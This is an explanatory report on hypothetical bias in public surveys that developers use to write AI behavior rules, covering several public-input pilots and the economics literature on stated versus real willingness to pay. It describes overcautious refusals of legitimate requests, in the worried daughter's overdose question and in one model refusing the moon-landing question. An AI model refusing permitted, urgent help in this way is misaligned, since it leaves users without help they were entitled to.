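# Hypothetical bias in public surveys used to set rules for AI behavior

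## What hypothetical bias is and how public answers become AI rules

Hypothetical bias is the difference between what people say they would choose when nothing depends on their answer and what they choose when the consequences are real. Economists have studied it for decades, mostly in surveys where people tend to say they would pay more for a cleaner river or a household gadget than they do when asked for the money. The problem now also arises in AI, where developers have recently begun to ask members of the public how chatbots should behave and to use the answers in the documents that guide training. If people would decide differently once a rule applied to them, a developer could follow their answers exactly and still produce rules the public does not want.

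Suppose a survey respondent, picturing a teenager in distress, agrees that a chatbot should refuse to discuss what amount of a common medicine is dangerous. Some months later, her father takes his heart tablets twice by mistake. At two in the morning she asks the chatbot whether a double dose is an emergency, and it declines to answer and gives her a telephone number. Her anger at the refusal is not itself hypothetical bias, because she may decide the next morning that keeping the teenager safe justifies one bad night. Her survey answer shows hypothetical bias only if she now thinks the rule is a bad one, because the answer was then a poor guide to what she would endorse while living under it.

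### From a survey answer to a trained behavior

Survey answers reach a model through a document, such as an AI constitution or a model specification. An AI constitution is a written set of principles that a developer uses to train a model. A model specification is a developer's published description of how its models should behave. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, publishes one called the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the company writes it mainly for human readers, so that employees, users and policymakers can debate what the model should do.

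The Model Spec contains hard rules, mostly prohibitions, that neither users nor outside developers can override, and a larger set of defaults that they can change. If the refusal in the example were a default, the daughter might have got her answer by giving the chatbot different instructions, but no instructions from her would have changed a hard rule. A mistaken survey answer therefore does more damage when it supports a hard rule.

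Several steps separate a respondent's answer from an AI's refusal, and other people control most of them. A public-input pilot (a trial in which a developer or research group gathers public views to shape AI behavior) starts with a question, typically about a sample reply or a proposed rule. Someone then aggregates the answers, for instance into the share of people who agree. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide, compared their views with its existing Model Spec, found that they largely agreed with it, and adopted some changes where they did not. In a design like this, disagreement prompts the company to reconsider a rule. A respondent who approves of a rule on paper but would object after living with it registers no disagreement, so hypothetical bias can affect the rules without the company noticing.

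Staff next have to turn the findings into text that settles hard cases, because a finding such as "people want honesty" is too vague to train or test a model on. Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to the Model Spec, dozens of employees have written parts of it, and a group from across the company approves the final version without a public vote.

The developer then trains the model, and the result can again drift from the text. OpenAI concedes that training may lag behind the document, that it sometimes teaches behavior the document rules out, and that no training process covers every situation. Even if training worked perfectly, the model would have only the conversation to go on, which rarely includes a user's full circumstances. The respondent approved a refusal with a teenager in mind, but the chatbot may have no reliable way to tell that teenager from a worried daughter, so the rule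 applies to both.

### How economists define and measure the bias

A stated preference is one a person reports when asked. A revealed preference is one an observer infers from a choice with real consequences, such as a purchase. Much of the research on the gap between them concerns willingness to pay, the most a person would give up to obtain a good or a policy. When a good has no market price, economists often estimate willingness to pay by contingent valuation, in which they describe a good or program in a survey and ask people what they would pay for it, or how they would vote if it cost them a given sum. *Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use* (Carson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2003) explains that the method gets its name because the values are contingent on the scenario the survey describes.

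Fitzgerald (2026), in *Identifying the impact of hypothetical stakes on experimental outcomes and treatment effects*, calls stakes real when a participant's choices map onto real payoffs or consequences, and hypothetical when they do not. The standard measure of the bias is then a difference between two averages:

hypothetical bias = average answer under hypothetical stakes − average answer under real stakes

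If the experimenter randomly assigns people to the two conditions, the difference estimates how much the missing stakes changed the answers. Many studies instead report the hypothetical average divided by the real one, so a ratio of 1 means no bias.

A small experiment with boxes of chocolates shows the bias as both a difference and a ratio. In *Some further experimental results on hypothetical versus real willingness to pay*, one group said what they would pay for a box, and their answers averaged 133.33 Swedish kronor. Another group bid real money in an auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, which gives bidders no reason to misstate what the box is worth to them. Their bids averaged 81.62 kronor, so the bias was 51.71 kronor, or a ratio of about 1.63. This is not strong evidence by itself, because answers varied widely within each group, the difference was significant only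 at the 10% level, and the two groups faced different kinds of question as well as different stakes. *Hypothetical versus real willingness to pay* (Johannesson, Liljas and O'Conor, 1997), an earlier study by the same team, found averages of 89.50 kronor for hypothetical answers and 87.40 for real ones, a ratio of 1.02 and no significant difference.

Answers about AI rules are usually approvals or disapprovals, so the ratio of hypothetical to real answers depends on which of the two is counted. If 70% of people approve of a refusal rule in a survey but 55% would vote for it in a binding vote, the difference is 15 percentage points and the ratio is about 1.27. For opponents, the shares are 30% and 45%. The difference is the same size with the opposite sign, but the ratio is 0.67, which looks like a larger discrepancy. The difference is therefore safer to quote for yes-or-no questions.

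A survey can also have zero average bias and still be wrong about many individuals, if as many people would abandon a rule under real stakes as would come round to it. Fitzgerald shows that an unbiased average for one item does not guarantee an unbiased estimate of how much people's answers change when the item changes. In his example, hypothetical stakes might not affect the average price people offer for a food product without a sustainability label, but still distort the extra amount they offer for the label. An AI developer choosing between two versions of a rule faces much the same problem, because the choice depends on how much people's answers change from one version to the other.

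### Three ways an answer can be hypothetical

A survey answer about an AI rule can be hypothetical in three ways, and a survey can fix one of them without fixing the others.

A respondent may lose nothing by giving a particular answer. In *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation*, written for the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, Arrow, Solow and colleagues (1993) worried that when a survey asks an open-ended question about the value of an environmental good, naming a large sum is "a costless way to make a point". Similarly, a respondent can express concern for vulnerable people by approving of a cautious chatbot, without giving up anything during the interview.

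The answer may also change nothing. Critics of contingent valuation told the panel that respondents do not take the questions seriously because the results bind nobody. Under Fitzgerald's definition, stakes can be real with any probability from zero to one. A survey that a company promises to consider falls somewhere in between, depending on what respondents believe about the company. Economists use the word "consequentiality" for a respondent's belief that their answer may affect an outcome they care about.

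Lastly, the respondent may never have experienced the result. People seldom have to put a dollar value on a public good, and Arrow and colleagues expected answers to such unfamiliar questions to change with trivial features of how a survey presents them. Similarly, someone who has never had a chatbot refuse an urgent question has to guess what that would be like, and she could guess wrong even if she is sincere and certain that her vote will count.

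Either shortcoming can occur without the other. Someone who uses a chatbot all day knows what refusals are like, but may fill in a survey that no one will act on. A voter in a binding referendum on a new technology affects the outcome, but has little experience of the technology. A developer could make survey answers consequential by promising to adopt the majority's view, but that would not give anyone experience of the rule. A month's trial of the rule would provide that experience, even if the developer then ignored the verdict.

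### What would count as real stakes for an AI rule

With chocolates, the real stakes are simple because the winner pays and takes the box home. An AI rule can have several kinds of downside, and no survey question states their total. The most direct is that the model refuses when a user needs help. A restrictive rule can also make answers worse or slower, for example by requiring the model to add warnings or check more before it replies. It may raise prices if the developer passes on the expense of extra safeguards. A permissive rule can lead to harm when a user follows dangerous advice or when someone injures a stranger with the model's help.

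Experimenters can make some hypothetical consequences real, such as lost time. In *Hypothetical bias and certainty calibration in a value of time experiment*, Swärdh offered subjects the chance to leave the session early if they paid a given amount of cash, and compared what people said they would do with what they did. He found a weak tendency to overstate willingness to pay, too small to distinguish from zero. A similar experiment could test reactions to a chatbot that is slower or refuses more often. But it would be unethical to expose people to serious harm to see whether they change their minds about a rule, so direct evidence will always be limited for harm, where the rules arguably matter most.

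The direction of the bias is also hard to predict, because AI rules affect people in different ways. In a valuation survey, it is easy to say yes because respondents will not have to pay the stated price. With an AI rule, either answer may have no consequences for the respondent. A person who never asks about medicines loses nothing by approving the refusal. Someone who is sure he would use the information sensibly can oppose it just as easily, since any harm would come to someone else. Some rules never apply to the respondents at all. For example, the Model Spec has extra safeguards for users under 18, which an adult without children can support or oppose without ever feeling the effect. So although surveys often exaggerate willingness to pay, we can't assume that they always exaggerate support for restrictions.

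### Where the problem came from

In the 1940s, a few economists suggested polling a representative sample of people about public goods as a substitute for a ballot. The Swedish economist Peter Bohm ran an early experimental test in November 1969 and reported it in *Estimating the demand for public goods* (Bohm, 1972). He invited a random sample of Stockholm residents to the national broadcaster, paid each of them 50 kronor, and asked how much seeing a new half-hour comedy program would be worth to them. He told them the program would be shown if their stated sums covered the 500-kronor cost. Each of five groups was given a different payment rule: the full sum they had named, a percentage of it, an amount decided by lottery, a flat 5 kronor, or nothing.

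Economists expected people to understate the program's value to them if they had to pay the amount they stated, and to overstate it if they did not. The averages for the first five groups fell between 7.29 and 8.84 kronor, and Bohm found no significant difference between any two of the four groups that faced some possible payment. He concluded that the danger of people misrepresenting their preferences "may have been exaggerated". A sixth group said what the program was worth to them, with no payment or decision depending on their answers, and averaged 10.19 kronor. Bohm took that as "still another reason to doubt the usefulness of responses to hypothetical questions". The experiment had weaknesses. Most of the instructions included an appeal against strategic answers, participants falsely believed that many other groups were answering alongside them, and Bohm screened the program whatever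 people said.

The question stayed academic until the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, when a great deal of money came to depend on it. The tanker ran aground in Alaska on 24 March 1989 and released 11 million gallons of crude oil. Lost fishing income has a market price, but the spill also meant a loss to people who would never visit Prince William Sound and still cared that it was unspoiled. Economists call this kind of value passive use value. It has no market price and can't be observed in anyone's behavior, so the State of Alaska paid for a contingent valuation survey.

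Carson and colleagues spent 18 months developing the survey on the Exxon Valdez spill. Interviewers visited a national sample of 1,043 respondents and spent about 40 minutes with each, nearly half of it explaining the spill and a proposed fleet of escort ships to prevent another. Respondents then said whether they would vote for the program if it cost their household a one-time federal tax, which the researchers set at random at $10, $30, $60 or $120. Support fell from 67% at $10 to 34% at $120. The team estimated a median willingness to pay of about $30 and multiplied it by the number of English-speaking households to get $2.8 billion, though no respondent had paid any tax. Exxon settled with the state and federal governments for $1 billion, on top of more than $2 billion it spent on response and restoration.

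Exxon had also sponsored its own research on the method and presented it at a conference. *Contingent Valuation* (Carson, 2012) recounts that the conference's overall conclusion was that contingent valuation is unreliable. By then, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration was writing the damage rules for future oil spills and needed to decide whether to allow such surveys. It appointed a panel of social scientists, led by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow, which reported in January 1993.

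Arrow and colleagues' panel accepted the main criticism, that people in hypothetical markets overstate what they will pay for both private and public goods. In one experiment they cited, researchers asked people to support stream flow in two Montana rivers. More people said they would contribute than contributed when asked for immediate cash, but among those who agreed, the amounts were similar in both conditions. This is a concern for surveys about AI rules because they mostly ask yes-or-no questions, and the overstatement was mainly in how many people said yes.

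Even so, the panel thought a careful survey could be "the starting point" for a court assessing damages. It recommended face-to-face interviews, a yes-or-no referendum question instead of asking people to name a sum, reminders of what else the money could buy, and conservative choices wherever the design left room for judgment. It did not think a formula could correct the answers afterwards: "No automatic or mechanical calibration of responses seems to be possible." In court, the government would have to defend its figure against the defendant before a judge or jury, whereas an AI developer that consults the public has no opponent built into its review. To check survey answers against outside evidence, the panel also proposed asking a sample of respondents the question from a real referendum and comparing their answers with the actual vote.

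## What the public-input pilots asked, and what participants had at stake

Since 2023, AI developers and their research partners have asked thousands of people how AI systems should behave. Developers have no past referendum to compare these surveys with, so anyone judging the answers has to start with how the pilots collected them. Participants' tasks ranged from voting on one-line principles to dividing an imaginary budget, and the pilots differed in how much participants had to think about a rule's drawbacks. None of the pilots described here had participants live with a rule and then say whether they still wanted it.

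### Voting on general principles

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, ran one of the earliest pilots in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that works on public participation in technology. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes a sample of 1,002 US adults that matched the population by age, gender, income and region. The researchers admitted only people who had recently discussed generative AI with friends or family and read news about it, because earlier trials without this filter had attracted more spam. Someone could meet both criteria without ever having used a chatbot.

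Participants voted on Polis, a website where people mark one another's short statements "agree", "disagree" or "pass". After 30 votes, they could add their own statements. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then reduced the statements to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense and requests that training alone could not meet, such as having the AI report illegal activity.

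The instructions told participants that the process would produce rules for training a chatbot, and that the researchers wanted their AI to behave in line with the public's values. Of all the pilots, this one gave people the clearest reason to think their answers would have an effect. Some economists argue that believing this is enough to make people answer truthfully, but Huang and colleagues do not report whether participants believed it.

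Participants gave up nothing by agreeing with a statement, and they could agree with statements that could conflict. The same person could vote for a chatbot that is as helpful as possible and for one that gives no information unless it is very confident. Both principles entered the final constitution. But if the daughter whose father has taken a double dose asks for help, and the model is only fairly confident of the answer, it cannot follow both. No participant had to say which should take priority. Huang and colleagues included each principle independently and left the model to resolve the conflicts, and they concede that choosing between principles will need "much more human input and care".

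To decide which statements to use, the researchers scored each one by group-aware consensus. They first placed participants on a two-dimensional map according to their votes, using a statistical method called principal components analysis, so that people who voted alike sat close together. A clustering algorithm then divided the map into opinion groups, and in this case it found two. A statement's score is the product, across the groups, of the estimated share of each group that agrees with it:

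group-aware consensus = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

The score runs from 0, when nobody in at least one group agrees, to 1, when everybody in both groups does. Multiplying the shares stops a large group from outvoting a small one. Suppose group A has 80% of the participants and group B has 20%. If 95% of A and 60% of B agree with a statement, it has 88% support overall but scores only 0.57. If 86% of each group agrees with a statement, it has slightly less support overall but scores 0.74.

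The team set the cut-off for a technical reason. Anthropic's existing constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, and the team thought training was more likely to work if the public version had the same number. The team added statements from the highest score down until they had 95 ideas, which put the cut-off at 0.723. With two groups, a statement reaches that score if about 85% of each group agrees with it. The median statement scored 0.70, just below the cut-off. A bias could have affected the selection only if it changed the order of the scores, for example by favoring some kinds of statement over others.

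The votes showed little disagreement. Huang and colleagues measured it with a polarization index, which is 1 minus the gap between the share who agree and the share who disagree, so it ranges from 0 for unanimity to 1 for an even split. The median was 0.25, which is what a statement would get if 85% agreed, 10% disagreed and the rest passed. The researchers took this as a sign of common ground that might cross party lines. They also noted that people who agree that an AI should be fair may still disagree about what it should do in a particular case, and the votes can't confirm or rule this out.

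Anthropic then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one using the public's and the other using the company's own. About half of the concepts in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public's principles put more weight on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities, and more of them described behavior to encourage rather than behavior to avoid. On a test for social stereotypes, the public model showed less bias in all nine categories, and the two models scored almost the same on language understanding and mathematics. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained why scientists think it was real, while the other refused to answer. On questions of political opinion, the public model refused more often.

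These results are good evidence that public votes can change how a model behaves, but weaker evidence about whether the voters would like the change. Paid raters from a separate company compared the two models in conversation and found little difference in how helpful or harmless they were. Huang and colleagues report no follow-up in which the 1,002 participants tried the model trained on their principles. They suggest that a future pilot could show people examples of model behavior to help them connect an abstract principle with its effects.

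### Ranking sample replies

OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) reports that about 1,000 people reviewed examples of model behavior and proposed rules in pilot studies, and that the early findings led to some changes to the Model Spec.

OpenAI recruited roughly 1,000 people in 19 countries for the collective alignment study it published that August. About a third lived in the United States, and all had to be able to read English. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably want different things from a chatbot. For each prompt, they ranked four possible replies, explained the ranking and rated criteria for a good answer.

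A concrete reply is easier to judge than a principle, because a participant can see what a cautious answer leaves out. But the prompts came from an imaginary user, so a participant who ranked a refusal first was not the person who needed the answer. In its account of the study, OpenAI also doesn't say what it told participants about how it would use their rankings.

To compare participants' rankings with the Model Spec, OpenAI gave the document to a reasoning model and had it rank the same four replies. Participants agreed with the model about 80% of the time. They never saw the Model Spec, so this figure does not measure their support for it. OpenAI also notes that the model had been trained on human preference data, which probably affected how it interpreted the document. Some of the agreement may therefore come from that training rather than from the written rules.

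Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed edits in two ways. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted changes and tested whether they brought the ranking model closer to the participants. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked the changes against participants' written explanations. Staff then reviewed the proposals.

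OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary of the study, gives the wording of one change OpenAI adopted. The Model Spec already allowed general persuasive political content. The new text clarifies that this means content for a broad or unspecified audience, about any politician, party or campaign, as long as it does not exploit the characteristics of a particular person or group. OpenAI did not adopt two other proposals that many participants supported. One would have allowed more political content tailored to particular audiences, which the company thought could enable large-scale individualized political targeting. The other would have allowed erotica for consenting adults, which OpenAI supported in principle but postponed until it had done more research and product work.

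Both proposals would have loosened the rules, so the participants were more permissive than the company. This fits the earlier point that survey answers need not be biased toward restriction. A participant who ranks one persuasive message sees a useful reply to one user and has no reason to think about a campaign that sends a million such messages. OpenAI acknowledges the problem, saying that people judged erotica, for example, without considering children's safety or emotional reliance. LLMBase's summary of the study makes a similar point about how much people can evaluate in a brief ranking exercise.

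The company's reviewers used their own estimate of the risks, which participants hadn't weighed. The reviewers may well have been right, but the study can't show what participants would have chosen if they had considered those risks too.

OpenAI says public input is less likely to change rules that rank higher in the Model Spec's order of authority. Surveys are therefore least likely to change the hard rules, where a mistaken answer would do the most damage, but people also have little chance to change a hard rule they dislike.

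OpenAI did not take its final proposals back to the participants. It concedes that it may have misread what they meant, and that finding out would require asking people directly about each proposed change and its effects on the model's behavior. Other feedback partly makes up for this. In its account of how it writes the Model Spec, OpenAI says many changes have come from feedback forms and public criticism as well as from organized consultation. People who complain through a form have often met the behavior they are complaining about, but they are not a representative sample because they choose to write in.

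### Asking some of the same people again

OpenAI did return to many of the participants, but to find out whether the criteria people had given for good answers would predict how they ranked new answers (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026, *CoVal*). In the original study, participants had rated each criterion from −10 to +10, with negative numbers for things the model should avoid, and could also write their own. After cleaning, the dataset contained about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts.

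For the follow-up, 685 of the original participants returned and saw only conversations they had rated before. Another 297 people, from 31 countries, joined them. They ranked three replies to each prompt: the one the original participants had liked best, a version rewritten to meet more of the criteria, and a version rewritten only to be clearer and more helpful. The follow-up used 140 of the prompts.

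When two replies scored differently on the criteria, people preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The criteria were better at predicting the whole group's average ranking, putting about three in four pairs in the right order. The first round of answers therefore helped predict the second, but it was a fairly weak guide to any one person's choices.

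This tests whether stated preferences carry over to new examples and new people. It can't detect hypothetical bias, because neither round had real consequences. If people approve of a cautious reply in both rounds but would resent it when they needed help, the results will match and both will be wrong about how people would react in practice.

*CoVal* also gives a small example of what happens when people rate good things one at a time. One prompt asked whether a universal basic income would help the US economy. Participants wanted figures from real trials, arguments on both sides, a short history of the idea, examples from other countries and a serious discussion of whether people would work less. Each request is sensible, but Hitzig and colleagues point out that an answer meeting all of them would be too long. Participants did not have to read such an answer. A shorter version of the dataset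 solves the length problem by keeping at most four compatible criteria per prompt. But the researchers chose what to drop using a formula and their own review, without asking participants which criteria they would give up.

### Discussing the choice before answering

Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab tries to get people to think about such choices before they answer. In a deliberative poll, a random sample completes a survey before and after reading balanced briefing materials, questioning experts and talking in small groups. Meta has used this method. The lab's *Understanding AI Adoption* lists a Meta Community Forum for every year from 2022 to 2025, and its *Artificial Intelligence Deliberative Experiments* lists Meta forums on generative AI.

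In November 2025, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab held its first forum for several companies at once, with Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. The subject was AI agents, which plan and take actions for a user, such as booking a flight or paying a bill. The lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that 503 people from the United States and India took part online. Academics and nonprofits checked the briefing materials for balance and accuracy, and some answered participants' questions in live sessions.

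Participants liked the idea of using agents for repetitive or low-risk tasks but were wary of using them for medical and financial ones. They were more open to the riskier uses if the agent had safeguards, such as having to ask for approval before completing an action. They also wanted agents to adapt to their culture by asking about their norms rather than guessing from their location or language.

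According to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, the questions concerned product and policy decisions with difficult trade-offs. This improves on voting for principles one by one, because someone who wants an agent to be both independent and safe has to consider how far the two are compatible. But a person can discuss a trade-off thoroughly without being affected by the result. He might decide that an agent should ask his approval for every payment, and only later find out how many payments he makes in a week. The record of deliberative polls outside AI is the best place to look for evidence on whether deliberation brings people's answers closer to what they choose in a binding vote.

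The companies had not publicly promised to adopt what participants recommended. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In* described the event as a way for the companies to get feedback on questions they were considering. Afterwards, Cohere's chief AI officer, Joelle Pineau, said the results underscored the importance of security, privacy and safeguards, which were already key areas for the company. Meta called the forum a possible blueprint for further consultation. Neither company named a product decision that the forum had changed.

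The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab hopes that informed opinion can provide "durable steers" for companies in a fast-moving field. Testing whether these opinions last would require surveying the same people again after they had used agents for a while, and no such survey appears in the published accounts of the forum. The lab has announced a second forum for 2026, with more companies and a wider range of subjects.

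### Putting the cost in the question

A survey can also state a rule's drawbacks directly. The Collective Intelligence Project does this in some of its Global Dialogues, international surveys it runs every two months. Its *2025 Global Dialogues Index* covers seven rounds with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries. Most questions are about how people use AI, how much they trust it and what they expect from it, so only some answers bear on how a model should behave.

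The sixth round was about agents. In *Frontier AI Agents with collective input*, the Collective Intelligence Project announced that it would address conflicts between values such as convenience, privacy, speed and oversight. Its *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports that around eight in ten respondents preferred agents that ask permission before acting in high-stakes situations, even if that makes them slower.

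This is better evidence for a rule than a vote on whether agents should ask for permission, because respondents knew that they would give up some speed. Still, they did not have to wait for anything, and "slower" could mean a few seconds or an afternoon. They also had little experience to draw on, since the project found that hardly anyone had yet let an AI handle their money. They may therefore have been guessing how much an interruption would annoy them and how often an agent would make a mistake without it. They would favor permission too much if they underestimated the annoyance, and too little if they underestimated the mistakes.

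The published results show no cost attached to other questions in the round. Among people who use AI daily at work, 94% wanted a human to step in when it makes an error. Three-quarters of respondents said automatic refunds for financial mistakes caused by AI were very important. These figures show that people value the protections, but not how much they would pay for them.

Participants in both the project and the Stanford forum wanted agents to ask for approval, but this agreement does not confirm the project's result. The two are not fully independent, because the project gave its findings to the forum. Even if they were, two surveys with no real consequences could agree because they share the same bias.

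In the 2025 index, 87.4% of respondents feared that children would become emotionally dependent on AI, and 73.1% supported actively discouraging attachment. Yet 54.5% of parents used AI companions themselves, compared with 42.2% of people without children. The project calls this a "Parent Paradox", but it would be evidence of hypothetical bias only if parents had endorsed a limit on their own use, or had rejected the limit once it applied to their children. Many people think that adults should be free to do things that children should not. The finding does show that support for a rule can depend on who has to follow it, so a survey should state clearly who that is.

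Zarinah Agnew, the project's research director, says it uses the answers as "ground truth" for testing AI models. It does not turn them directly into rules. One test measures how well a model predicts what people from a given group and culture will say. The project is also building a framework to test whether AI agents act as people prefer, including how they balance asking permission against speed.

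Hypothetical bias would carry over into such tests. If people overstate how much they want to be asked for permission, an agent that asks too often will score well. A model that predicts survey answers perfectly will reproduce any bias in them. Neither test can reveal the problem, because both use the survey answers as the standard.

### Dividing a fixed budget

*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, November 2026), a Google DeepMind study, went further by making participants give something up within the exercise. It tested whether AI agents could represent individual people in policy discussions. In the basic version, an agent interviews a person about a topic and then argues for that person's views in a discussion with other agents, while another AI drafts the policy.

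The researchers first tried this with language models playing people with invented life stories. In 1,000 discussions, agents representing these characters wrote rules for AI swarms, which are groups of agents that work together with little human direction. Each discussion could last from 5 to 20 rounds, but all of them ended after 5 because the agents already agreed.

The characters were easily satisfied. Asked to rate from 1 to 5 how well a policy represented their perspective, they gave their own group's policy an average of 4.65 and the policy of a group in which they had no agent 3.97. In 90% of cases, a character found the rule it most wanted in its own group's policy. The policies were also similar, with 916 of the 1,000 requiring human approval for some kinds of action.

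Language models may be more agreeable than people, and Anthis and colleagues did not intend the simulations as accurate forecasts of human behavior. But the same problem can arise with human participants, because a list of up to ten rules has room for nearly everyone's favorite, and the format doesn't force anyone to say what they would give up for it. The low polarization in Anthropic's pilot may have a similar cause.

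The researchers therefore replaced the open statements with a budget. Participants had to divide 100% of the funding among four priorities for a topic. For education, for example, the priorities were to give AI tools to all students, restrict AI so that students learn without it, protect students from harm and misinformation, and teach them how AI works. Someone could agree with all four in a Polis vote, but under the budget, giving more to one priority meant giving less to another. Both the outcomes and the risk that someone would be dissatisfied varied more under this format.

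The human experiment included 746 people from the United States, recruited to match the population by age, gender, race or ethnicity, and political affiliation. Each went through three processes on three different topics. In one, they joined a discussion with four AI agents playing other people. In another, an agent interviewed them and spoke for them. In the third, a single AI interviewed them and wrote the policy by itself. Participants divided the budget before and after each process.

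Participants' budget allocations changed by an average of 15.4 percentage points when they took part in the discussion themselves and 13.9 points when an agent represented them. If the researchers calculated this as they did the study's other budget differences, by adding up the changes and halving the total, a typical participant moved about 15 of the 100 points between priorities. That is a lot for a short online exercise, and it suggests that many people did not start with firm views about the budget.

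Some of the movement may be noise, however, because people who divide 100 points twice will seldom give exactly the same numbers, and the experiment had no group that answered again without a discussion. The difference of 1.5 points between the two processes is more reliable, since both would have contained the same kind of noise. The experiment also can't show whether the second answer was closer to what a person would want in practice. Participants might have learned something about the topic or given in to four articulate AI agents.

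Participants in the study had to make trade-offs, but they had nothing at stake. A participant who gave 40 points to restricting AI in schools had 60 left for everything else. But no school received any money or changed its policy, and no participant's child lost access to a tutor. The instructions described a process that "distributes funding" and creates a policy, but did not say that anyone would carry it out. A fixed budget makes it harder to say yes to everything, but it leaves people just as free to choose priorities that would burden them only in real life.

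Anthis and colleagues asked participants to rate their satisfaction on a 10-point scale. The average was 7.6 for direct discussion, 6.9 for representation by an agent and 6.1 for the single AI. Participants also rated the final allocation. They gave these ratings during the same session, so they were judging a document and the process behind it without having lived with a policy.

Using agents as representatives also adds a step between a person's answer and the final rule. In a separate experiment with 5,947 simulated discussions, the final budget was closer to a character's preferences if its agent wrote longer messages or was less cooperative. An agent could report someone's views perfectly and still have too little influence because it wrote shorter messages or cooperated more.

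### How the pilots compare

Participants in these pilots stood to lose nothing by choosing one answer over another, beyond a very small chance of changing a model they might one day use. Even when they had good reason to think a developer would use their answers, as in Anthropic's pilot, they could not know how much one vote would matter or what the resulting rule would be like. The table compares what each group of participants knew and had at stake. "Not reported" means the published account does not give the information.

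| Pilot | Participants | Told their answers would be used? | Trade-offs | What came of it | Later check with participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 1,002 US adults | Yes, for rules to train a chatbot | None | A model trained on the public's principles | None reported |
| OpenAI, August 2025 | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Not reported | None between principles | Some edits to the Model Spec; other proposals refused or deferred | None on the final proposals |
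| Hitzig and colleagues | 982 people, including 685 from OpenAI's August study | Not reported | Only between whole replies | A public dataset of criteria | Returning participants ranked new replies |
| Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, November 2025 | 503 people in the US and India | Not reported | Yes, in discussion | No specific product change named | None reported |
| Collective Intelligence Project, 2025 | More than 6,000 people in 70 countries | Not reported | In some questions, such as permission against speed | Tests for AI models; findings shared with the Stanford forum | None reported |
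| Anthis and colleagues | 746 US adults | Not in the instructions | Yes, a fixed budget | Research findings only | Satisfaction ratings in the same session |

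## The case for discounting what people say

Many economists expect people to exaggerate when they have nothing to lose, as in the AI pilots. On this view, respondents who approve of a rule to protect teenagers get the satisfaction of supporting it, but some would withdraw their support if they had to put up with the refusals themselves. A developer should therefore assume that 70% approval in a survey overstates real support, which may be less than a majority.

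Some economists distrust policy polls altogether. One, writing for Econlib, notes that rent control does well in polls, but voters in heavily Democratic Massachusetts banned it statewide in 1994. A single vote is weak evidence, so the case for discounting survey answers rests mainly on several hundred comparisons between what people said they would pay and what they paid.

### How far stated values exceed real ones

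Several teams have pooled these comparisons in meta-analyses. List and Gallet (2001) gathered 58 observations from 29 experimental studies and concluded that people overstate values by a factor of about three.

Murphy, Allen and colleagues (2005), in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, reexamined that dataset. They found that two extreme values came from a single study, which had used one method to get the hypothetical answers and another to get the real ones. They kept only studies that used the same method for both, which left 83 observations from 28 studies. The median ratio of hypothetical to real values was 1.35, so people in a typical comparison overstated what they would pay by about a third. A few much larger ratios raised the mean to 2.60. The ten largest averaged 10.3, and the other 73 averaged 1.54.

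*The criterion validity of willingness to pay methods*, a 2019 review by Kanya, Sanghera and colleagues, covers 159 comparisons of hypothetical and real payments from 50 papers. One large gap comes from a study of gifts to protect rainforest, in which women said they would give $27.97 on average and gave $3.23, while men said $72.22 and gave $6.14. In the 84 comparisons that reported averages for both conditions, the hypothetical value was 3.2 times the real one on average. Only 54 had the statistics needed for a pooled estimate that gives more weight to more precise results, and that estimate was 1.79.

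The largest of these meta-analyses, Penn and Hu's *Understanding Hypothetical Bias* (2018), drew on 131 studies. Hu told Crane that people said they would spend about twice what they actually spent (*In surveys, people say they'll pay twice what they're actually willing to*, 2018). He thought the true gap might be even larger, because the "real" spending mostly took place in experiments, where people may know they are being watched. The gap looks much smaller for ordinary consumer goods. *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2019) combined 77 studies and found an average overstatement of 21%.

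Atozou, Tamini and colleagues (2020), in *Factors Explaining Hypothetical Bias*, reanalyzed the literature with a statistical model that accounts for similarities among results from the same study. Their 462 observations had a mean ratio of 2.11 and a median of 1.41.

| Meta-analysis | Evidence | Average ratio | Median or weighted ratio | Larger bias for public goods? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List and Gallet | 58 observations, 29 studies | About 3 | Not reported here | Yes |
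| Murphy and colleagues | 83 observations, 28 studies | 2.60 | 1.35 (median) | Depends on the model |
| Penn and Hu | 908 observations, 131 studies | Almost 2 | Not reported here | Yes |
| Kanya and colleagues | 159 comparisons, 50 papers | 3.2 | 1.79 (weighted) | Higher average, but mixed results in regressions |
| Schmidt and Bijmolt | 115 effect sizes, 77 studies | 1.21 | Not reported here | Consumer goods only |
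| Atozou and colleagues | 462 observations, 87 studies | 2.11 | 1.41 (median) | No |

### Why the estimates differ

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice between mean and median. A handful of very large ratios can double the mean while barely changing the median. The median better predicts what an ordinary survey will produce, but it can be falsely reassuring. Murphy and colleagues looked for a pattern in the studies with very large ratios and found none, so a developer cannot reliably tell in advance whether its own survey will be among them. The medians also include surveys that used a technique to reduce the bias. Without those, Atozou and colleagues found a median of 1.58 and a mean of 2.52.

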